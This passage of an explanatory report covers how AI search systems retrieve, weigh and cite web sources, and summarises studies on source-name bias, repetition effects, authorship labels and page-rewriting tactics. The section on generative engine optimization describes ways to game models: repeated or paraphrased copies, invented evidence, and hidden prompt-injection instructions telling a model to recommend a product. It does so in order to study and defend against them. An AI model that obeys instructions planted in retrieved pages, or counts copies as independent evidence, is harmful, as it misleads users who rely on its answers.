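# How language models judge source credibility and how that judgment is gamed

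## How a model with web search selects, reads and cites sources

A language model generates text from patterns it learned in training and cannot look anything up by itself, so developers connect models to search engines. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to read before it answers. AI search products such as ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews apply this method to the open web, and each returns one written answer with links to some of its sources. In a search agent, the model decides what to search for, when to search again and when to answer. A deep research agent is a search agent built for long tasks. OpenAI's developer documentation describes runs that last several minutes and often draw on hundreds of sources.

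In all of these systems, the model or the software around it picks pages to read, weighs conflicting claims and chooses which pages to credit. Many people have a stake in those choices, and some now write specifically for the model. Whether they succeed depends on a series of separate steps, and most studies observe only one or two of them.

### From question to citation

The model may not search at all. In OpenAI's programming interface, web search is a tool that the model can choose to use, depending on the question. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 consumer questions to four AI search products, up to ten times each. Only 42.2% of ChatGPT's runs included a citation, which they attribute to ChatGPT skipping the search when a question asks for a definition. ChatGPT can also search without citing anything, so it searched at least this often. The share of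 answers with citations varies widely by subject. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 90 days of answers and found that ChatGPT cited something in 69% of those about US home internet, but only 35% of those about a niche kind of business software.

When the model searches, it seldom uses the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for CCR8 drug development, look at the results, and then search for one named compound and a conference. Google calls its version "query fan-out". A question about a weedy lawn sets off simultaneous searches on herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Chen and Koudas replayed 651 questions through OpenAI's API. The model wrote about four queries per question, kept 43% of the question's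 words, and in 28% of its queries added a brand that the user had not named. Two runs on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries, so a publisher has no fixed query to rank for.

The search returns more pages than the model will use, so many systems add a reranker, which reorders the retrieved pages before the model reads the top few. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) formalises this as three steps: a retriever orders the whole collection by relevance to the query, a reranker reorders the best *n*, and the generator writes from the result. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), the reranker in an AI search product scores credibility as well as relevance. If so, the system partly judges sources before the model reads them. Outsiders know little about how it does this. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" and that it guarantees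 nobody a place.

After searching, the model reads the pages and writes an answer that cites some of them. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Part of this difference comes from the order in which the model reads the pages. When Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources in rotated order, the model behind ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 nano) cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) showed no such effect. Both models are small, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger ones.

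A model can alternate between searching and reading before it answers, so a page it finds early can affect what it looks for next. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracted the queries and candidate pages from the data stream that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser. GPT-5.5 in its fast "Instant" setting issued 1.45 queries per answer, gathered about 23 main candidate pages and cited 6.5. GPT-5.4 in its "Thinking" setting, on a smaller set of questions, issued 11.8 queries over 3.2 rounds of searching, gathered 74 candidates and cited 7.8. It used an operator to restrict the search to one website in 25% of its first-round queries and 55% of its later ones.

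Cited pages can also differ in how much they influence an answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that one page may be linked but contribute little, while another supplies the definitions and numbers for several paragraphs. Some content comes from no page. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, Chen and Koudas found no cited page that named it, so the model had apparently supplied the brand from memory.

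### The citation identity

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance that an answer cites a given page as a product:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search is used) × Pr(page retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

The third factor combines reranking, reading and writing. Suppose a product searches on 50% of runs of some question, retrieves a particular page in 20% of those searches, and cites the page in 30% of the runs where it is retrieved. The page is then cited in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%, of answers. If the publisher rewrites the page and that citation rate rises to 45%, the page is cited in 4.5% of answers, provided nothing else changes. But if the new wording also matches the model's queries less well and retrieval falls to 12%, the page is cited in 2.7% of answers, which is less than before the rewrite.

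A fixed-context experiment, in which the experimenters hand the documents to the model, sets the first two factors to one, so it would measure only the rise from 30% to 45%. Martinez uses this to explain how large gains in such experiments can coexist with small or negative effects in tests that include retrieval.

Rewriting a page can improve both its chance of being retrieved and its chance of being cited once retrieved. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports a simulated pipeline in which a simple keyword retriever searched pools of 50 competing pages and passed the top ten to the model. Automated rewriting raised the share of cases in which the target page reached the model from 51.7% to 67.4%. Among those cases, the citation rate rose from 85.2% to 89.4%, and the overall citation rate rose from 43.6% to 59.8%. Retrieval improved by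 30% in relative terms and citation after retrieval by 5%, so most of the overall gain came from better retrieval.

The identity holds only if the model never cites a page that it did not retrieve. Chen and Koudas checked this for ChatGPT and found all 22,315 cited addresses among the sources that its searches returned. Their check assumes that the list of returned sources is a true record of retrieval. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, argue that on the public products they captured, lists that look like the set of retrieved pages behave like lists written along with the answer. They run a company that sells visibility measurement, but this argument undercuts the simplest version of what such companies offer. Multiplying rates computed from such a list misses any citations that fall outside it, and so understates the citation rate.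 For most consumer products, the second factor can still only be guessed.

Each factor can be manipulated, but publishers have the least control over the first, because the question largely determines whether the model searches. To raise the second, someone can mass-produce pages for every phrasing a model might search, or post on sites that the product already retrieves often. The third depends on wording, order, and anything on the page that makes it look trustworthy. A model's memory is outside the identity, but Chen and Koudas hypothesize that changing what a model remembers about a brand would change both its searches and its answers. They did not test this.

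### Source credibility and message credibility

Source credibility is how far a claim deserves belief because of who makes it, rather than what it says. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) takes two types of source credibility from older research on how people judge computers and websites. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a type of source. For example, most readers expect a government registry to get a birth date right more often than an anonymous account does. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report about a particular source. Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* gives a .org domain name as a web example of presumed credibility and an award from a computer magazine as an example of reputed credibility. It adds surface credibility, which comes from a site looking professional, and earned credibility, which comes from a user's own experience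 over time. A model that finds an unfamiliar site during a search has no such experience to draw on.

Readers judge a source by credibility cues, which are observable features they take as signs of reliability, such as a publisher's name, a citation or a confident tone. A cue is evidence of reliability only as long as it is hard for unreliable sources to copy. A .org address, for example, is not evidence, because anyone can register one.

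Message credibility is the plausibility of the content. A page that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is hard to believe no matter who publishes it. Message credibility and source credibility usually vary together on the web, so it is difficult to tell which one influenced a model's answer. Schuster and colleagues separated them by inventing people and organisations and giving the model two tables that differed in a single detail, with both values equally plausible. Any change in the answer after they added source names had to come from the names.

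### What good judgment would require

A good judge weights each source in proportion to its reliability. In probability theory, this weight is expressed by the source's likelihood ratio, which is the probability that it would make the claim if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the claim if the claim were false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the prior odds are even, one source with a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

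Eight such sources with independent errors give odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1, which is a probability of 99.98%. Eight copies of one source give odds of only 3 to 1, because once the first copy exists, the other seven would appear whether or not the claim was true. Each of those seven has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. A reader who treats the copies as independent sources will feel nearly certain of a claim that has a one in four chance of being false.

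Many real cases fall between these. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result that, for normally distributed errors, *k* sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, eight sources are worth about 1.8. In the paper's own yes-or-no setting, three agreeing reports from one source are worth between one and three independent reports, depending on how far they share their errors. The rule "count each source once" ignores this difference. Shao and colleagues gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on reports that shared a source but erred independently. Both models followed it in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct answer.

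Outright copying is common enough to matter, though. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used a text-matching detector to link 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through wire services, shared ownership and syndication. This is a lower bound because many matching articles were outside the sample. The detector also missed all 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Research agents' searches also return such echoes, meaning copies or paraphrases that add no independent evidence.

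The evidence on whether models discount repeated reports is mixed. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints credited to different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and fell to zero when a note explained that all the reports reprinted one wire story. Phi-4 still accepted 82% with the note. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models discount exact repetition at least in part. Repetition is harder to discount when the wording varies. Without a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the false claims when the three reports used different words, and rewording a report is easy.

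Good judgment also includes abstention, declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. If a reader wants 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, three independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 3 are enough (27 to 1), but eight copies of one such source are not. Schuster and colleagues offered models the option "Can't be answered" when two equally plausible tables disagreed and nothing else could decide between them. Most of the models they tested rarely chose it. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally raises accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models worse at abstaining on questions that don't.

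### Where optimization becomes deception

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing content so that AI-generated answers use, cite or recommend it. The name comes from a November 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. In their experiment, they rewrote one of five pages that had already been given to the model. Much of GEO is harmless. For example, a shop that puts its opening hours in plain text helps both customers and models.

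Google tells website owners that its AI features use its ordinary ranking systems and that they don't need special files for AI or text rewritten for machines. It treats pages mass-produced to manipulate AI answers as spam, and warns that "inauthentic mentions" on other sites help less than people think. Google offers no data for these claims and has an interest in publishers believing them. Outside Google, Chen and Koudas found partial support for its advice. Among pages of the same website, those with question-and-answer blocks or structured data received no more citations than the rest, but those whose titles closely matched users' questions did receive more.

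Because honest and dishonest GEO both work by changing text that a model reads, Martinez locates the boundary in the change itself and proposes four tests, all of which it must pass:

- The meaning survives: the facts and their qualifications remain true.
- The evidence is authentic, so that a reader can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs the user and contains no hidden instructions to the model.
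- The publisher discloses any commercial interest and does not invent faults in competitors.

Moving a key fact to the top of a page generally passes the four tests, but a made-up testimonial fails however well it is written. The tests work better for single pages than for campaigns, since a firm could publish the same accurate, openly commercial page under eight names and arguably pass all four while creating the false impression that eight independent sources agree. They are also hard for a search product to apply, because it has access only to the finished page and not to the draft, the data or the contract behind it.

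The second and third tests correspond to different attacks. False evidence is a claim that the model may accept as true, such as an invented laboratory result in favour of a camera. Prompt injection is text containing instructions for the model, such as to recommend the camera whatever the other pages contain. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes a related distinction between attacks that change which evidence reaches the model and attacks that use retrieved text to carry instructions. The two attacks also need different remedies, because a model that never followed instructions in retrieved pages would be safe from injection but just as exposed to the invented laboratory result. For the same reason, the success rate in an injection study mainly measures how readily the model follows instructions, and reveals little about how it weighs sources.

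## Experiments that change the named source and keep the text

The simplest test of whether a model weighs sources is to show it the same text under two different source names and see whether its answer changes. These tests are fixed-context experiments, so they do not show whether a search would have found the page.

### Invented sources and equally plausible facts

Schuster and colleagues built their pairs of conflicting tables from a dataset of 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities. They altered one attribute at a time, such as a birth date or a building's capacity, to make 7,440 pairs. They also invented the sources, which were newspapers in fictional towns, government offices such as a civil registry, social media accounts with random handles, and private persons with common American names. A model cannot have learned in training which of these newspapers is careless,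 so if it favours one table, it is responding to the kind of source rather than to a particular one.

They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, where B stands for billions of parameters), OLMo-2 (7B, 13B and 32B), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B). Each model saw two tables and a question, and had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, first without source names and then with them. Their preference measure is the difference:

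SP = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability of A as a share of the combined probability of A and B. If a model gives A 50% when the tables have no names, and 62% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from an anonymous account, SP is +12 points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the probability without names removes any tendency to favour one of the two values regardless of source. Many models also favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so every pair appeared in both orders. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, which suggests that SP understates source preferences. "Preference" means only this shift in probability, and the paper explicitly does not attribute preferences to the models themselves.

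All 13 models favoured a table attributed to any of the four kinds of source over one marked "No source available". Part of that preference may be a reaction to the phrase itself. When the researchers left it out, the advantage of institutions shrank, and naming an individual helped in only some models.

When both tables had a source, the overall order was government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual. Every model's order was transitive, so none favoured a newspaper over a person, the person over a social media user, and the social media user over the newspaper. The overall order stayed the same with different answer symbols, a reworded instruction, a prompt that drew less attention to sources, and a third answer option that let the model abstain. With the reworded instruction, however,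 only nine models ranked both institutions above both kinds of individual.

The gaps between sources in this hierarchy can be small. In Gemma 3 4B, a government source gained 29.6 points against no source, but only 3.4 points against a social media user.

Schuster and colleagues then varied details within one kind of source. They gave newspapers circulation figures, which are easy to fake, and gave accounts follower counts. All the models favoured the more popular source. To check that the models were not just favouring larger numbers, they relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

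Demographic details had much weaker effects. Most models leaned slightly towards local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people. The preference for women differs from the human studies that the paper cites, which found that people give more credence to men.

### Repetition against authority

The preference for government sources is easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with a conflicting claim from social media, then strengthened the social media claim in three ways that distinguish the effect of an extra copy from that of an extra source. The shift in this table is the average change in the preference measure compared with the same conflict without the extra copy or source.

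| How the social media claim appeared | Copies of the table | Accounts named | Average shift | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points | Government |
| One account with the same table twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points | Social media |

Nearly all of the reversal came from the second copy. Attributing that copy to a second account added only about four points. A reader who weighed evidence by likelihood ratios would give weight only to the second account. The comparison is a little uneven because a second name adds a few words to the prompt, while a second table adds a dozen lines, so the models may be responding to the amount of agreeing text. Even so, someone trying to game them would gain more from repeating the text than from attributing the copy to a second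 account.

Models also favored repeated tables with no source over single tables with a named one. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither side had a source, so the names did reduce it somewhat. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models partially discount exact repetition, which is compatible with these results because a large effect can remain after the discount.

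The researchers also told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to ignore simple repetition. This generally weakened the effect, but it restored the original order only in the largest Llama model. Further training worked better in Gemma 3 4B, the only model on which they tried it.

### Real outlets, journals and shops

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used real source names, which can show how a model treats Reuters or Breitbart, as invented newspapers cannot. The study tested 12 models: GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 1B, Phi-4 and Phi-4 Mini, Mistral Nemo and Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B, and two small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. Each model chose between two items with the same meaning but different source labels. The task was to pick the news article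 with the higher journalistic standards, the paper better suited to a university seminar, or the product that was the better purchase. The news and research pairs were differently worded versions of one story or abstract, while the product descriptions were identical.

The score for each source is the percentage of its comparisons that it won. Content is equal and order is balanced, so every source should score about 50% if names have no influence. The spread of the scores therefore measures how strongly names influence a model. A model that always followed a strict ranking of 60 outlets would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 29 points. When models chose between news articles, the standard deviation was 21.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 18.1 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The smallest models generally had weaker preferences.

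Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.0 on the same test, while DeepSeek's model built on the same Llama base scored 4.1. The two models were trained differently after the base model, so later training can apparently create or weaken source preferences. For shops, only GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 had a spread above 7 points. Only some models trust famous brands, and only on some subjects.

The effect of a name also depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the paper was medical and 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. The retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51%, close to chance, for groceries. A sensible reader would treat specialists in roughly the same way, but there were odd exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics,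 above a specialist conference on machine translation.

Khan and colleagues tested whether names still matter when the texts differ. They collected 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of each event, and asked models to pick the best of the three articles. They ran the task with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles. Most models picked articles from right-leaning outlets less often, and showing the names increased the gap. But the models did select right-leaning articles that appeared under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Counting only which articles a model recommends would therefore make a preference for certain outlets look like a preference for certain political content.

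Telling models to set aside preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article had little effect, and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist choices. Instructions worked well in a second case study, where models chose between Amazon sellers of the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time when asked to prioritise price, up from 48.4%, and the fastest 69.3% of the time when asked to prioritise speed, up from 53.9%. It seems easier to give a model a new criterion than to make it drop an old one, which may also explain why Schuster and colleagues only partly succeeded when they told models to ignore repetition.

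The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appears with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase in many documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it in fewer and ranked high. If this association doesn't produce the preference, a publisher would probably gain little by repeating such phrases next to its own name, although the study did not test this.

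### Ratings and choices

It would be much easier to ask a model which sources are credible than to infer it from thousands of choices. Yang and Menczer did something like this in a 2025 study of news sites. According to Khan and colleagues, models in that study rated each site's credibility in isolation, without an article to judge. Such ratings are a good substitute only if they predict what a model does when two sources disagree.

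When models are asked to rate the credibility of sources, their ratings often match the direction of the preferences they show when sources conflict, but exaggerate the strength. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of contrast, giving 195 cases. In 139 of them, the rating favoured the same source as the model's earlier choices, and the preference was significantly stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one source in its choices and the other in its ratings. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured young people over old people when resolving a conflict, but rated old people as more credible. The models also agreed with one another more in their ratings than in their choices.

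Khan and colleagues found the same gap with real outlets. GPT-4.1 Mini's direct ratings of news outlets had a spread of 29.0 points, almost a strict ranking, compared with 18.1 when it chose between articles. Replacing the outlet's name with a credential made some models inconsistent. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when ranking them, but outlets with more followers when choosing articles. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. All models were consistent only on the h5-index, a citation measure for journals and conferences, where they always preferred higher values.

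Khan and colleagues' follower results look less consistent than those of Schuster and colleagues, whose models all favoured popular accounts. The study designs may explain the difference. Schuster and colleagues compared accounts with fewer than 100 followers to accounts with at least 1,000, while Khan and colleagues used the actual follower counts of established outlets, where a difference is weaker evidence of reliability.

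A rating can also contain information that the model fails to use. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this with five models: Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models scored web domains for authority from 0 to 9, and the paper compared the scores with PageRank, which measures how many important sites link to a site. Given only the domain name, Qwen3 32B reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

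Models that judged several sites together usually did worse when they were also given an excerpt from each page. When Qwen3 8B scored ten sites at once, adding excerpts lowered its correlation from 0.67 to 0.29. The researchers suspect that long, varied excerpts draw the model's attention to surface features. But excerpts helped with pairs of sites that had nearly equal PageRank, raising Qwen3 32B's accuracy in picking the higher-ranked site from 37% to 73%.

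PageRank is a questionable standard for this purpose. All the models scored government sites much higher than PageRank did, and most did the same for social media platforms. Yao and colleagues blame PageRank for the first difference, since a local education department may have few incoming links and still be the authority on its own affairs. They blame the models for the second, which they think mistake a famous brand for a reliable one. Both readings are plausible, but they rest on the researchers' own judgement of the sites, not on the benchmark. Agreement with PageRank can show that a model recognises prominent websites, but prominence is only loosely related to accuracy.

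The final part of the study measures accuracy more directly. The researchers wrote 120 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and current affairs, and gave the models ten web pages for each, chosen to mix high and low PageRank. The five models answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly when they read all ten pages. In another run, each model scored the ten addresses for authority and answered from the top-scoring page alone, which raised accuracy to between 63% and 77%. Selecting one page by relevance instead gave 38% to 63%, so reading less does not alone explain the gain.

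In the run with all ten pages, the prompt also listed each page's address. The models therefore had the information they needed to tell good sources from bad, but mostly failed to use it until a separate step forced them to. The size of the gain depends on the test, which had only 120 questions and concentrated on topics where obscure sites often mislead. Still, this is better evidence of a gap between how models rate sources and how they use them than a disagreement about which of two invented people is more credible, because these questions had correct answers.

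### Human and AI authorship labels

Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, changed a different part of the source, the label saying whether a human or a language model had written the page. They gave GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B ten documents per question, one of which contained the answer, and asked for an answer with citations. Llama 3 had rewritten some of the documents without changing their content. The labels were absent, true or swapped. When labels were present, the document containing the answer had one label and the other nine had the opposite one.

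This table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that pointed to the relevant document, for 500 questions from a collection of real Google queries.

| Model | Actual author of the relevant document | No labels | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AI | 47.6 | 52.7 | 42.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Human | 51.0 | 53.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | AI | 49.2 | 57.2 | 45.4 |
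| Llama 3 8B | Human | 53.5 | 59.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 63.3 | 65.9 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 64.1 | 66.1 | 60.3 |

In every row, the human label raised precision and the AI label lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The gap between the labels reached 15 points in Llama 3 and about 6 points in GPT-4. The result also held when the researchers put the labels on documents that AI had not rewritten.

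The labels mainly affected which document the models credited and had far less influence on the answers themselves. The share of responses containing the correct answer never differed by more than about three percentage points between the two labels. The effect on citations is substantial for a publisher who wants them, but the labels mattered little for a user who wants the right answer, at least in this test, where only one document had the answer and the others did not contradict it.

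Earlier research had found that models favour text written by models. Abolghasemi and colleagues present their result as a competing hypothesis, but both could be true, since a model might favour the style of AI writing and also penalise text labelled as AI-written. In a small test by Schuster and colleagues, the label's effect varied between models. When they attributed one table to a "User" and the other to an "AI Assistant", larger models generally favoured the user and smaller ones the assistant, except for the Gemma models, which all favoured the user.

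### Impersonation and claimed provenance

Khan and colleagues looked at whether models recognise a news outlet under its different identities, such as its name, web address and social media handles. Rankings were usually similar across these identities, but diverged when the handle did not resemble the name. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck.

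Here, a genuine account loses credit because its handle abbreviates the name. Khan and colleagues warn that a deceptive account could also gain credit because its handle looks right. They did not test any impostors, so how often one would succeed is unknown.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* distinguishes claimed provenance, the origin stated in the text itself, from authenticated provenance, the origin established by something outside the text. A model treats identical input identically, so if it gives extra weight to certain words, anyone who can put those words in its input gets the same extra weight. More careful reading cannot solve this. The system needs a signal that the writer cannot produce, such as a cryptographic tag that software checks with a key the writer does not have.

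On the web, a page's address is harder to fake than its byline. An impostor can write "Associated Press" on a page but cannot serve it from the agency's website, though they can register a similar-looking address. In the experiments with swapped labels, the source line is only text in the prompt, and the model cannot check it.

The same paper provides a formula for how much a source cue can matter. Suppose a message proposes the answer *v*, and *y* is an alternative. The model's odds of *v* against *y* then follow the rule

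log(odds after) = *w* × log(odds before) + *t*

The term *t* is the message's contribution, including any effect of the claimed source, the wording and the way the message arrived. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, *w* is 1 and *t* is the logarithm of the source's likelihood ratio. On arithmetic problems, nine models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families had values of *w* between 0.20 and 0.65, so they partly discarded their prior view as soon as outside evidence arrived.

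If a model favours its own answer by 9 to 1 and a source's claim multiplies the odds of the rival answer by 3, the model still favours its own answer by 3 to 1 when *w* = 1. When *w* = 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, and the same claim tips the model to the rival answer. Modest extra weight on an official-sounding source can therefore decide the outcome, even when the model had good grounds for its original answer.

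Arithmetic with a proposed result is very different from weighing news reports, and other models may behave differently. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether the way a claim arrives affects a much newer model, Claude Opus 5. The model had to state which colour code belonged to a fictional item, or abstain. When a false code appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant, the model adopted it in none of 22 usable trials. When the code appeared as the result of a tool call, as if software had looked it up, the model adopted it in 14 of 24. In a repeat four days later, the model adopted the code in 0 of 24 trials when it came from the assistant's statement and 7 of 24 when it came from the tool call.

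The earlier gap in favor of tool results may have had less to do with the tool than with whether the prompt presented the claim as a record to consult. In a third study, Bronder told the model in advance that two records would follow, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model adopted the false code in 60 of 60 trials when it came as text and in 57 of 60 when it came from the tool.

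In the first study, Bronder also wrapped the tool result in extra information that marked the record as unchecked. The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, about as often as without the wrapper. It also used the record less when the code was correct, giving 3 right answers out of 12, down from 11. The wrapper changed several things at once, so this result does not isolate the effect of the word "unchecked".

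### Correct preferences and current models

Swapping labels at random gives strong evidence that a name affects the model's choice, because nothing else differs between the two conditions. For the same reason, these experiments can't show whether the effect is good. When two invented birth dates are equally plausible, neither is correct, so a model that always sided with the registry could not score better or worse than one that always sided with the anonymous account.

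A fixed ranking of source types would be wrong in many real cases. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. They were right to do so, and a ranking that always placed newspapers above individuals would be wrong here. To test whether a model makes such distinctions well, researchers would need sources with known records of accuracy, and conflicts in which the usually reliable source is sometimes wrong.

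A second limit is that the models in the label experiments are well behind those people use in late 2026. The largest open-weight model was Qwen2.5 72B, and the commercial ones were GPT-4, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano. Schuster and colleagues also required an immediate one-letter answer, and Yao and colleagues switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, which is some reason to expect them in newer ones. But the contrast between the two Llama-based models shows how much a different training procedure can change these preferences, so the results are not a reliable guide to what a present-day system prefers.

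The label experiments also didn't let the model check claims, which a search agent can do. Before his main studies, Bronder ran a version of the colour task in which Opus 5 could call a reliable verification tool. It called the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code.

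## Experiments that rewrite a page to win more of the answer

In a second group of experiments, researchers keep the source the same but rewrite the page's text, then check whether a model believes the page more, cites it earlier or gives it more space in the answer. The first results suggested that simple edits worked well. Later studies mostly found losses or only small gains, largely because they measured a different step between the question and the citation.

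### Relevance and signs of reliability

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked what makes a model choose one web page's answer over another's. They had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect pages arguing for each answer. A model then read two paragraphs, one from each side, and answered yes or no. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairs in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, in both reading orders. The five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, all date from 2023.

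The researchers next had a model edit the paragraphs that argued for "yes". As a control, they added a closing line thanking the reader. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, including one that only added an opening line stating which question the text was about.

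The weak effect of references is partly defensible. The models had no web addresses or publication dates and could not look anything up, so a reference in an anonymous paragraph gave them little information. The effect of the opening line is harder to defend, because that line contains no evidence for either answer.

Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were. The ratings had little relation to the win rates. Schuster and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and choices for source names.

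Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They took 100 product reviews, replaced the brands with invented ones, and had GPT-4o write pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 factors, such as whether the page gives a price. They gave both versions to six models as if a web search had returned them, and recorded which version each model cited first. They tested each pair in both orders and repeated the runs, for a total of 252,000 trials.

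The table gives odds ratios for half of the factors. An odds ratio of 3 means that, with order balanced, a model gave its first citation to the first-named version three times as often as to the other.

| Versions compared | Lowest odds ratio among the six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first, listed second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
| On topic, off topic | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Recent date, old date | 14.4 | over 10,000 |
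| Price given, no price | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| Query's terms present, missing | 6.0 | 40 |
| Confident, hedged | 2.7 | 754 |
| Claims with evidence, without | 2.1 | over 10,000 |
| Consistent, self-contradictory | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Clear sections, dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Some of these estimates are unstable, and the largest mean only that one version almost always won. The paper lists topic, position, price and date as four "gatekeepers" with odds ratios above 100, but its odds ratios for price are between 6 and 30 in the three GPT-5 models. The two pages in the position test were otherwise equivalent, so the result shows that models break ties by order. It doesn't show how large a difference in quality a better position could outweigh.

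Evidence helped a page in the study by Vishwakarma and colleagues, but references did not help in the earlier study by Wan and colleagues. The studies measured different things, since Wan and colleagues recorded which side of a dispute the model took, while Vishwakarma and colleagues recorded which of two pages the model credited when the pages agreed on the facts. In all six models, an old date hurt a page more than a self-contradiction did, even though a publisher can change a date in seconds.

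Relevance also seems to matter on live products. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) analysed two million citations by four AI search products. The match between a page's content and the prompts was the strongest predictor of how often the products cited the page. The study compares pages that already had citations, so it provides little evidence about why other pages have none.

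### The first GEO experiment

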